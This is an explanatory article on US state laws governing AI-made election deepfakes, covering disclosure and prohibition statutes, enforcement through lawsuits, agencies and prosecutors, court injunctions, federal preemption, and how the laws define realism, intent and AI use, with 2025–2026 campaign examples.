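# Disclosure rules and candidate lawsuits in US state election deepfake laws

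## What state election deepfake laws are and the legal terms they rely on

State election deepfake laws regulate realistic, AI-made fakes of political candidates. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counted 31 US states with such a law by July 2026, according to the Pluribus News article *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*. Most of these laws allow a fake to run if it carries a notice. A few ban such fakes outright, and many let the targeted candidate sue. Congress has passed no comparable law, so a video that is legal in one state can be a crime in another.

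An ad from Georgia is a typical example of what legislators had in mind. On November 10, 2025, the US Senate campaign of Republican congressman Mike Collins released an AI video attacking the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, over a government shutdown, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*. In the video, Ossoff tells the viewer that he has just voted to keep the government closed. He says people tell him this will hurt farmers, but that he wouldn't know, saying, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." He then dismisses people on food assistance because they don't come to his fundraisers.

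Ossoff said none of this. The Collins campaign wrote the words, took the image from Ossoff's official Senate portrait and used AI to generate the voice, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). The columnist first heard of the video from a friend who was incredulous that Ossoff would say such things. A small on-screen notice disclosed that the video came from AI, but phone viewers could see it only by opening the video to full screen and clicking again to clear the caption covering it.

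Collins's campaign did not apologise and told the newspaper that it would "continue to use all methods permissible under the law", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026). Georgia had no statute on election deepfakes, and WSB-TV (2025) described the ad as legal under current laws.

### The basic terms

The Ossoff video is an *election deepfake*: a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. Much AI campaign material falls outside that definition. Greg Dolezal, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Georgia, ran an AI ad that depicted Muslims invading suburban neighbourhoods. It caused more outrage than the Collins ad, but it did not fabricate a rival's words. Other cases are borderline. Reuters'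 *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes how the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made an AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, and had it recite social media posts that he had really written years before. The committee fabricated the performance, including remarks praising the posts ("So true") that Talarico never made on camera.

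Some definitions of deepfakes include the maker's purpose. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a running table of state bills, describes deepfakes as depictions meant to damage a candidate's reputation and deceive voters. If a statute requires such a purpose, whoever enforces it must prove the maker's intent as well as facts about the video.

An *AI disclaimer* is a legally required notice telling viewers that AI made or altered an ad's content. California requires political committees to use the wording "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." The notice on the Ossoff video resembled an AI disclaimer, but no Georgia law required it or set its size, wording or position. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later described the notice as marking the video a spoof. That description matters in many states because their laws contain a *satire exemption*, a clause stating that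 the law does not cover parody or satire.

The statutes divide mainly into *disclosure laws*, which allow an election deepfake if it carries the required AI disclaimer, and *prohibition laws*, which forbid certain election deepfakes even with one. WashU Law's *Political Media* gives the example of Minnesota's prohibition law, which bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, with or without disclosure, when the person spreading them intends to injure the candidate or influence the election. Under a disclosure law, a dispute over the Ossoff video would depend on the notice, including whether text hidden behind a caption counts. In Minnesota, it would depend on consent and intent.

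The large majority of states with election deepfake laws require disclosure. When 20 states had such laws, the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 18 that relied on disclosure, with Texas and Minnesota as the exceptions. The proportion has since stayed about the same. In *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, Walker (2026) reported in October that the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted about 31 states regulating political deepfakes, of which at least 28 require disclosure.

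Many of the laws also apply only during a *pre-election window*, a set number of days before an election. Texas has a 30-day window. Georgia's Senate Bill 9 would have made it a crime to publish a knowingly false AI fake without a disclaimer within 90 days of a primary or general election (Capitol Beat, 2025). The House passed its version 152 to 12, but the bill died in January 2026. It would not have covered the Ossoff video, which Collins's campaign released 190 days before the May 2026 primary and 358 days before the general election.

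Legislators limit these laws to a window before an election partly because a short restriction on political speech is easier to defend. But campaigns can do a lot before the window opens. PolitiFact reported that by June 22, 2026, months before the Texas window, AI ads from a group called Citizens for Sanity had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Zelly Martin, a communication scholar at the University of Tampa, told the outlet that much of the damage would already have happened by the time the Texas law applied.

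### Three routes of enforcement

A deepfake law affects a particular ad only after someone invokes it. Depending on the state, the candidate, an election agency or a prosecutor can do this, and some states allow more than one of them to act.

A candidate can sue for a violation of a deepfake law only if the law includes a *private right of action*, a provision that lets a person harmed by a violation sue without waiting for the state to act. The candidate decides when to file and what to ask for, pays the lawyers, and has to persuade a judge. Without this provision, a candidate may still have older claims, such as defamation.

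Filing a complaint with an election agency costs a candidate less than suing, but the agency, often the secretary of state or an election commission, decides whether to investigate, how fast, and whether to seek a penalty. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Oregon secretary of state's office was investigating whether an AI video broke the state's disclosure statute. The inquiry followed a series of outlandish clips in which Jonathan Lockwood, who had run for Congress, depicted political rivals. Lockwood was no longer a candidate when the article appeared.

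Criminal prosecution is the most severe of the three. A candidate can file a criminal complaint, but a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. In Texas a violation is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious grade below a felony. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor there, filed a criminal complaint in September 2026 against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The campaign later took the ads down, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody".

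Candidates often begin with a cease-and-desist letter, a lawyer's demand that the other side stop, with an implied threat to sue if it doesn't. The letter has no legal force of its own. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic House candidate Rebecca Cooke sent one to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, on September 30, 2026, over a fake in which Cooke promises to profit from corruption. Walker reported that Van Orden responded publicly with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

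### Court orders and damages

What a candidate can get from a lawsuit depends heavily on when the judge acts. Suppose that Georgia had had a disclosure law with a private right of action, that the Ossoff video had appeared during the period it covered, and that Ossoff had sued the next morning. His lawyers would have filed a complaint, which opens the case, and a request for a *temporary restraining order*, a court order lasting days that a judge can grant quickly, sometimes before hearing the other side. In federal court, an order granted without notice to the defendant lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. State rules vary, but the purpose everywhere is to prevent changes until both sides can argue.

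The parties would argue over a *preliminary injunction*, an order that holds until the court decides the case. A judge grants one only after a hearing. The judge usually considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the burden on the defendant, and the public interest. A preliminary injunction therefore takes longer to get than a restraining order and is harder to get lifted. Neither order is a final ruling on the case.

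A judge who orders a campaign to stop running an ad has *enjoined* the campaign. A deepfake law can also be enjoined, which means a court has blocked the state from enforcing it, either against everyone or only against those who sued. Courts have enjoined some of these laws.

*Damages* are money that the losing side pays for the harm it did. A court normally awards them at the end of a case, after the parties have exchanged evidence and gone to trial, which can take a year or more. By then the voting is over. Ballots are secret, so nobody can identify the voters a fake misled, and the law doesn't let those voters vote again. An award of damages also doesn't unseat the winner. To challenge the result, a candidate generally needs a separate proceeding called an election contest, which has its own grounds and short deadlines.

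Damages compensate candidates poorly for election deepfakes. To recover damages for a lost election, a candidate would have to show that the video, rather than the economy or a poor debate, moved enough votes to change the outcome, and then put a dollar value on a term in office. Legal fees and injury to reputation are easier to value, but they matter less to the candidate than the election. Voters who believed the fake would receive nothing.

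Courts treat harm as irreparable when money can't make up for it. Damages awarded later can't restore lost votes, which gives a candidate a strong reason to ask for a court order early in the case. The prospect of paying damages may also lead campaigns to label their fakes. But once an unlabelled ad is running, only an order issued while people are still deciding can protect their votes, and in states with early or postal voting, some will have decided weeks before election day.

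### Growth since 2019

Texas enacted the first of these laws in June 2019, and California followed that October. No other state passed one until 2023, as generative AI made convincing fakes easy to make. Minnesota and Washington passed laws that May and Michigan did in November, bringing the total to five before the 2024 election year.

Many states enacted election deepfake laws in 2024, with Idaho, Indiana, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin doing so in March alone. Montana became the 25th state with such a law in May 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and Maryland became the 30th in May 2026, according to its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana enacted its law in June, and the count was 31 in July, though it depends on whether one includes laws that have expired or that courts have struck down.

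According to Public Citizen, election deepfake laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. But Louisiana's governor vetoed two earlier bills in June 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in March 2025. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll in Georgia, two-thirds of Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats said government should do more to regulate AI. Legislators there still did not adopt a framework for campaigns because of concerns about free speech. Todd Jones, the Republican who chairs the state House technology committee and had endorsed Collins in the Senate race, plans to try again in 2027.

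### The absence of a federal rule

No federal statute specifically governs deepfakes in campaign ads, even in races for Congress. The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026, a bill that went to a House committee on July 23, would require a statement in political ads that use AI-generated images, audio or video. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act (2026) the same month, according to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), an announcement from Schiff's office. The bill would add AI content to an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles elections, has said that AI disclosure would be a priority in 2027 if his party retook the House, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads*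 (2026).

In May 2025, a US House committee took up a budget proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. A year later, Public Citizen was still warning of similar efforts.

In July 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, for a rule on artificial intelligence. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and voted on September 19, 2024 not to write one, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses.

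That narrow ban covers a candidate or candidate's agent who purports to speak or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that other candidate or party, and anyone who falsely claims to represent a candidate or party to raise money. One could argue that a fake Ossoff who introduces himself by name is the Collins campaign purporting to speak for Ossoff, or that an ad with an AI notice, posted by an openly hostile campaign, does not purport to speak for him. The commission decides such questions case by case. The ban does not require labels.

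The Federal Election Commission (FEC) also could not have settled a misrepresentation complaint in the last weeks of the 2026 campaign, because only two of its six seats were filled and it needs four members to act, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day* on October 7. On December 1, a Senate committee advanced two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate expected to vote on December 7 (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Two new members would let the commission hear misrepresentation complaints again, though the statute it applies still does not mention AI.

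## Finding which state law applies and whether it is in force

A campaign lawyer or election official looking at a suspect ad has to find the state's statute and then check that no court has blocked it. Published counts are not enough for either step. Several organisations say 31 states have election deepfake laws, but they do not all count the same 31, and a few of the laws they count can no longer be enforced or have little to do with elections.

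Public Citizen's table of state bills, last updated on June 15, 2026, lists at least one enacted bill in 33 states. Two of those states no longer have a law in force. Massachusetts enacted a provision on November 20, 2024, two weeks after that year's general election, and set it to be repealed on February 1, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. A federal court permanently blocked Hawaii's law in early 2026. That leaves 31 states, the same number that Pluribus News attributed to Public Citizen in July.

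Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, reached the same result. Its July 30 article *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026) reported that 33 states had enacted laws on political deepfakes and that the laws in Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. Ballotpedia had counted 28 states in January. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont passed their first such laws in 2026, which accounts for the increase, so the two organisations are probably counting the same states.

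*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) says 31 states had election deepfake laws on the day of the midterms, but it relies on a newspaper article from July. Illinois may have changed the number since then. Legislators there added a deepfake provision to a larger elections bill in May, and Public Citizen's June table listed the bill as still pending.

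### Differences between the trackers

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that serves state lawmakers, also counts 31 states. According to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*, 29 of them have laws in effect, and courts have permanently blocked laws in the other two, California and Hawaii. This is why some news reports say 29.

Public Citizen and NCSL each count 31 states, but only NCSL includes Hawaii, so NCSL must leave out one that Public Citizen counts. That state is probably Pennsylvania. Public Citizen includes it because of SB 649, a general law against digital forgery enacted in July 2025 that does not single out campaigns. That same month, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed Pennsylvania among the states where election deepfake legislation was still pending. In March 2026, *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks* (Huangpu, 2026)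 reported that the state had no restrictions specific to AI in elections.

Pennsylvania's election-specific bill, HB 811, passed the state House unanimously in 2025 and then sat in a Senate committee. It would let candidates sue over fakes that someone knowingly spread close to an election without disclosing the use of AI. Candidates can already ask a prosecutor to look at a malicious fake, but no state election law will require a label until HB 811 or a similar bill becomes law.

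Tennessee's law, by contrast, is about elections. Public Citizen's table lists it only as SB 1624, but its companion bill in the state House, HB 1513, is called the Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act. Both chambers passed it without a vote against. According to PRIA's *Tennessee HB 1513*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, the act has required labels on deepfakes of candidates since July 1, 2026 and lets the candidate sue. It protects incumbents more than challengers, because a deepfake of an incumbent needs a label at any time but a deepfake of a challenger needs one only in the months before voting.

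Excluding Pennsylvania, 30 states have an election-specific law that is at least partly enforceable. Adding California back to the NCSL figures gives the same total. California counts because one of its disclosure statutes survived the court rulings.

Other lists are inconsistent too. WashU Law includes New Jersey for a 2025 law that sets criminal penalties for deepfakes. Public Citizen leaves out New Jersey but counts Pennsylvania's general law. For Idaho, WashU Law names a statute on sexually explicit fakes instead of HB 664, the election law. It also dates New Hampshire's HB 1596 to March 2024, five months before the enactment date Public Citizen gives. A tracker is useful for finding a bill number, but a lawyer then has to read the current code and search for court cases.

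### Whether Oregon bans deepfakes

The trackers also differ on which states have prohibition laws. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. NCSL lists only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, and classes the other 28 as disclosure states, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). An Oregon campaign therefore can't tell from the trackers whether a label makes its ad lawful.

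Ryan also reported four prohibition states, but the fourth is probably California, so the matching count may not support MultiState. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted California's blocked law as one of three without an exception for labelled ads, and Maryland's ban came a year later.

Oregon's SB 1571 is a disclosure law. According to the Oregon Legislature's digest, the bill "requires a disclosure of the use of synthetic media in campaign communications" and sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for violations. The digest describes no ban on ads that carry the disclosure. The enacted text (Oregon Legislature, 2024) exempts satire and parody. A table prepared by Montana legislative staff for lawmakers there and Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) also describe it as a disclosure law.

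Maryland prohibits election deepfakes, but its law may not help a candidate much. The law requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and does not define that harm. A prosecutor who proves only that a deepfake misled people about a candidate may not have proved a violation.

### The state laws in December 2026

The table covers all 33 states on Public Citizen's list. It follows NCSL's classification, except that it lists California's three 2024 statutes separately and Pennsylvania's law as a general one. For states with several bills, it gives the main ones.

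| State | Statute | Enacted | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | HB 172 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Arizona | SB 1359, HB 2394 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| California | AB 2355 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| California | AB 2839 | 2024 | Prohibition | Blocked; state appealed |
| California | AB 2655 | 2024 | Duties on platforms | Blocked for X and Rumble |
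| Colorado | HB 1147 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Delaware | HB 316 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Florida | HB 919 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Hawaii | SB 2687 | 2024 | Disclosure | Struck down |
| Idaho | HB 664 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Indiana | HB 1133 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Kentucky | SB 4 | 2025 | Disclosure | In force |
| Louisiana | HB 459 | 2026 | Disclosure | In force; excludes federal candidates |
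| Maine | LD 517 | 2026 | Disclosure | In force |
| Maryland | SB 141 | 2026 | Prohibition | In force |
| Massachusetts | H 5100 (one section) | 2024 | Temporary provision | Expired February 2025 |
| Michigan | HB 5144 | 2023 | Disclosure | In force |
| Minnesota | HF 1370, HF 4772 | 2023, 2024 | Prohibition | In force; challenged in court |
| Mississippi | SB 2577 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
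| Montana | SB 25 | 2025 | Disclosure | In force, except against two plaintiffs |
| Nevada | AB 73 | 2025 | Disclosure | In force |
| New Hampshire | HB 1596, HB 1432 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| New Mexico | HB 182 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| New York | 2024–25 budget, Part MM | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| North Dakota | HB 1167 | 2025 | Disclosure | In force |
| Oregon | SB 1571 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
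| Pennsylvania | SB 649 | 2025 | General forgery law | In force; not specific to elections |
| Rhode Island | S 816 | 2025 | Disclosure | In force |
| South Dakota | SB 164 | 2025 | Disclosure | In force |
| Tennessee | SB 1624 / HB 1513 | 2026 | Disclosure | In force |
| Texas | SB 751 | 2019 | Prohibition | In force |
| Utah | SB 131 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |
| Vermont | S 23 | 2026 | Disclosure | In force |
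| Washington | SB 5152 | 2023 | Disclosure | In force |
| Wisconsin | AB 664 | 2024 | Disclosure | In force |

A law's title can mislead readers about its type. South Dakota calls its statute an act "to prohibit the use of a deepfake to influence an election", but NCSL classifies it as a disclosure law. A state's type of law can also change. In August, *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026) proposed that Utah ban realistic, unauthorised fakes shortly before conventions, primaries and general elections.

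Some relevant laws do not appear in such lists. Louisiana passed a separate act in May 2026 that requires campaign calls to disclose an AI copy of a public figure's voice. Some states also give everyone a property-like right in their own face and voice, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The firm names Virginia, which has no election deepfake law, as a state where a candidate could sue under such a right, though some of these laws exempt political campaigns.

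Massachusetts had no replacement for its expired provision during the midterms. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that the state House passed two bills in February 2026, one a ban and the other a labelling rule, but that the Senate had not acted on either by late August. By then a Republican candidate had used an AI clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram ad.

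### Laws that courts have partly blocked

A court order blocking a state law may protect only the plaintiffs, even when a headline suggests that the law is blocked for everyone. In September 2026, Montana Free Press ran the headline *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Judge Susan Watters's order stops the state's attorney general and its Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces campaign rules, from enforcing the law against two plaintiffs: Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the Accountability in State Government PAC, a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. They planned to run AI ads in state legislative races and feared prosecution because the commissioner had acted on complaints during the primary. Other Montana campaigns must still follow the law, though they could cite the ruling if the state tried to enforce the law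 against them.

Hawaii's order goes further and permanently blocks the 2024 law itself, Act 191, in a suit by the satire site The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, according to State and Federal Communications' *Hawaii's Election Deepfake Law Struck Down* (2026). That July, Hawaii passed a law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent. The new law does not specifically regulate elections, so a candidate using it would first have to show that it covers a campaign ad.

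California enacted three laws in September 2024, and two of them were challenged in court. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024 on free speech grounds, and permanently blocked its enforcement on August 29, 2025. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label such content. Mendez barred the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble. California appealed in September 2025.

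The third law, AB 2355, was not at issue in those cases. It still requires political committees to put an AI disclaimer on ads that AI generated or substantially altered. It is much narrower than AB 2839 because it doesn't apply to a private citizen who makes and posts a fake, and it lets a committee keep running a fake that it labels. For example, *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (The Mercury News, 2026) describes a July 2026 ad that showed Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as his successor. Whether AB 2355 applied to that ad depends first on whether a political committee was behind it. In August 2026, California legislators were trying again to regulate AI campaign content.

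California also had an older statute, which let candidates sue over deceptive fakes distributed near an election without a notice disclosing the manipulation. Mendez's orders concerned the 2024 laws, so a candidate there may still be able to sue under the older statute if it remains in the elections code.

### Races for Congress and the presidency

Many of the best-known fakes of the midterms, including those of Ossoff, Talarico and Cooke, targeted candidates for Congress. State deepfake laws are more vulnerable to legal challenge in congressional races than in races for governor or the state legislature.

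Some statutes specify whether they cover federal candidates. Louisiana's disclosure law excludes them, so a fake of a congressional candidate needs no AI disclaimer under it. Minnesota's law explicitly protects federal candidates, but McCoy and Ovtchinnikova (2024), in *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations*, doubted that the state could legally apply it to ads about federal candidates. Both are election lawyers at the firm Venable, and McCoy used to work for the FEC.

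The doubt comes from *preemption*, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 regulates money in federal campaigns. An FEC regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Effect on State law*, provides that the act displaces "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office". A campaign could argue that this wording covers a state rule about the contents of a US Senate ad, and that federal law already specifies which notices campaigns must put on their ads. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* explains that those notices mainly identify who paid for the ad, and that they apply whether or not AI made it.

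A state would reply that the regulation is about campaign finance. The regulation's next paragraph lists the subjects that federal law takes over: how committees organise and register, how they report money, and how much they may raise and spend. The list does not include faking an opponent's voice. The regulation also lets states run elections and punish voting fraud, and a state could argue that deceiving voters with a fabricated confession is closer to fraud than to fundraising.

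The campaign's argument seems stronger against a labelling duty on political committees, like the one in AB 2355, than against a ban on malicious fakes that applies to everyone. The labelling duty resembles the notices that federal law already requires of committees, while the ban looks more like an ordinary law against deception. But the regulation's opening words are broad enough that a state could lose either case. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case about an election deepfake law.

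People have used the state laws in congressional races anyway. The Oregon investigation of Jonathan Lockwood concerns ads from his run for the US House, including one showing Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. Lockwood told the state that nobody could mistake the ads for reality. In October 2026, an Eau Claire resident filed a complaint with Wisconsin's ethics commission over Van Orden's use of an AI image of Cooke, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026). An investigation or a complaint does not establish that a state has the power to punish a federal campaign.

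Kentucky has a disclosure law, but national political committees still ran AI ads in a Republican congressional primary there. One ad showed a candidate holding hands with the left-wing representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. Local reporters found no disclosure of AI in the ads, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Video in competitive congressional race spotlights challenge of regulating AI-generated political content*.

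Two other federal laws can limit state deepfake laws, and both apply to state races too. Section 315 of the Communications Act generally bars broadcasters from censoring ads that candidates buy for their own campaigns. *AI in Political Advertising*, a guide from the law firm Dickinson Wright, predicts that challenges based on Section 315 will weaken state AI disclaimer rules.

The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, people generally can't sue a platform such as YouTube or X over something a user posted there. Mendez blocked California's AB 2655 because he held that Section 230 overrides it. He did not rule on the free speech claims that X and Rumble had also made. The ruling helps platforms but does not protect a campaign that makes and posts a fake.

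### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by overriding the state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from that year's budget bill. A proposed amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted generally applicable laws from the ban, including those that protect a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Under that wording, a state law giving everyone control of their own likeness would have had a better chance of surviving than one requiring AI disclaimers on campaign ads.

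On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To overturn an election deepfake law this way, the federal government would have to sue the state and persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

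## Deciding whether an ad needs an AI disclaimer

Whether a campaign ad needs an AI disclaimer depends on the state. Some states require one on almost any campaign ad that contains AI-made material, even if nobody could mistake it for real footage. Others require one only on a fake that would mislead a reasonable viewer, and many of those laws also depend on what the maker knew or intended.

Michigan has both kinds of law. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a notice on any paid political ad "generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence", whether or not it deceives anyone. The *Michigan Election Law* makes it a crime to distribute certain deceptive AI fakes within 90 days of an election, unless they carry a disclaimer. A campaign there has to check both, because an ad that one law doesn't cover may still be covered by the other.

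The table compares eight laws from seven states. The last three rows are prohibition laws.

| Law | Technology | Realism test | Intent | Communications covered | Satire exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Generative AI | None stated | To injure a candidate, or to deceive about a ballot issue | Political ads | No |
| Louisiana | AI | "Reasonable observer" | None for the label; needed for a criminal penalty | Appeals for a vote | No |
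| Michigan, finance act | AI, wholly or substantially | None | None | Paid ads | Yes |
| Michigan, election law | AI | "Reasonable viewer or listener" | To harm a candidate and to deceive voters | Any distribution | No |
| Wisconsin | Generative AI | None | None for the label; needed for a penalty | Campaign and issue messages, audio or video | No |
| Maryland | AI or other digital technology | "Ordinary person" | One of several listed aims | Any creation, use or distribution | Yes |
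| Minnesota | Any technical means | "Reasonable person" | To injure a candidate or influence the result | Any distribution | No |
| Texas | Any | None stated | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Video only | No |

### Any use of AI or only deceptive fakes

Wisconsin's law is among the broadest. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) requires a label on campaign audio or video that contains content "substantially produced in whole or in part by means of generative artificial intelligence". The requirement applies even if no candidate appears, so it covers an AI-made shot of an empty factory as well as a fabricated confession.

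A broad rule like this is easy to apply because the campaign only has to know how it produced the ad, and officials don't have to guess what viewers believed. But the factory and the confession get the same label, so voters can't tell from it whether a candidate's words in the ad were invented. A narrower law requires the label only on fakes that could mislead people. But the campaign then has to judge how believable its own ad is, and if it would rather not label the ad, it has a reason to decide that nobody would believe it.

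An earlier version of Louisiana's bill required a disclosure whenever campaign material contained an AI-created image or likeness of a candidate, according to Louisiana House Legislative Services' *HB 459 Engrossed* (2026). The final text, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026), requires one only if the ad also looks to a reasonable observer like "an authentic record of the actual speech or conduct" of a candidate or of an official facing recall.

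The final text also requires that the ad falsely appear to replace someone's likeness with the candidate's. An ad that puts a candidate's face on another person's body, the example in the Kansas Press Association article, clearly qualifies. A scene that AI generated from nothing may not, because it replaces nobody. A cloned voice in a radio ad may not qualify either, because this condition mentions only likeness, while the bill's statement of purpose mentions a candidate's "image, likeness, or voice". A court could read the condition broadly in light of that purpose, but a defendant would argue for a narrow reading because the law carries criminal penalties.

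### The technology and the amount of AI

Florida, Louisiana, Michigan and Wisconsin regulate only content made with AI. New York's law also covers media created or modified with software or "any other computer-generated or technological means", according to City & State (2026). The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* covers fakes that depend substantially on "technical means" and excludes human impressions. Texas's law doesn't mention technology, so a video with a lookalike actor could arguably qualify.

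The difference matters when a campaign denies using AI. In the summer of 2026, Michigan Values PAC spent $365,000 on cable ads attacking Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, according to Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026). One of Brink's supporters filed a complaint alleging that the group had used AI without disclosing it. The ad appears to place footage of Brink on a folder on President Trump's desk, and the group denies that it used AI. If an editor put the shot together by hand, neither Michigan law applies, no matter how convincing it looks. New York's definition would also cover the editing software, so the parties would be left to argue about whether the picture deceived anyone.

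An official usually can't settle such a dispute by watching the ad. The project files and testimony from the person who made the ad would help, but a group has little reason to volunteer either.

States also differ on how much of an ad must be made with AI before it needs a disclaimer. Michigan's finance act applies to ads made "in whole or substantially" with AI and does not define "substantially" in that section. A fully generated speech clearly meets that standard, while a real speech with the background noise removed by AI probably doesn't. A real interview with one AI-made cutaway is harder to classify. Florida's law covers content made "in whole or in part" with generative AI, according to the Florida Senate's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024). The generated content must also meet the law's other conditions, so a small amount of harmless AI content does not require a disclaimer.

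### The person in the ad

Florida requires a label only if the generated content appears to show "a real person performing an action that did not actually occur". That person doesn't have to be a candidate, so a fake of a popular sheriff denouncing a candidate could need a label if the maker meant to injure the candidate. Minnesota's ban and Michigan's election law also protect any depicted individual. Louisiana's law protects only candidates and officials facing recall. *Regulating the Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024) describes Washington's law as covering synthetic media that depicts a candidate.

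Even apart from preemption, it is unclear how far Michigan's AI disclosure rule applies to federal races. The disclosure section of the finance act covers ads relating to "a candidate for federal, state, or local office in this state". But a spokesperson for the Michigan Department of State told the news site Bridge Michigan that the act's general definition of a candidate excludes those running for federal office, so the department does not apply the rule to them. The department was still reviewing whether the rule covers outside groups that spend money on federal races, which is the issue in the Brink complaint. The election law does not have this problem because it defines "election" to include federal elections.

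### Realism and the false event

Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that some of the AI attack ads in those elections were easy to recognise as fake and others were not. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) describes AI videos that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman saving the city. It also describes videos that showed Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky in an invented three-way romance with two left-wing congresswomen. Nobody would believe the Batman videos, but some viewers might believe at least a few seconds of the Massie ones.

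Statutes that include a realism test word it in different ways. Michigan's election law applies if a reasonable member of the audience "would incorrectly believe" that the person shown really said or did what the ad depicts. Maryland's applies if an ordinary person would take the fake for "an actual visual or audio representation of the person depicted". Indiana's law, according to Power, covers inaccurate media that a reasonable person could not recognise as altered.

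These tests can give different results for the same ad. Suppose an AI video shows a lifelike governor walking across a lake. A viewer might take the face and voice for real footage and assume that an editor added the water. That viewer does not believe the governor walked on water, so the ad would probably not meet Michigan's test. But a Maryland prosecutor could at least argue that the viewer took the figure for a real recording of the governor.

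Most of the laws that target fakes also require that the depicted event never happened. This requirement is hard to apply to the ad in which James Talarico's AI double recites his real social media posts. Taken literally, Florida's wording would cover the ad, because the recital is an action that did not occur. A campaign would reply that the ad accurately reports the candidate's own words and that only the delivery is artificial. That argument doesn't apply to the invented remarks in which the double praises the posts.

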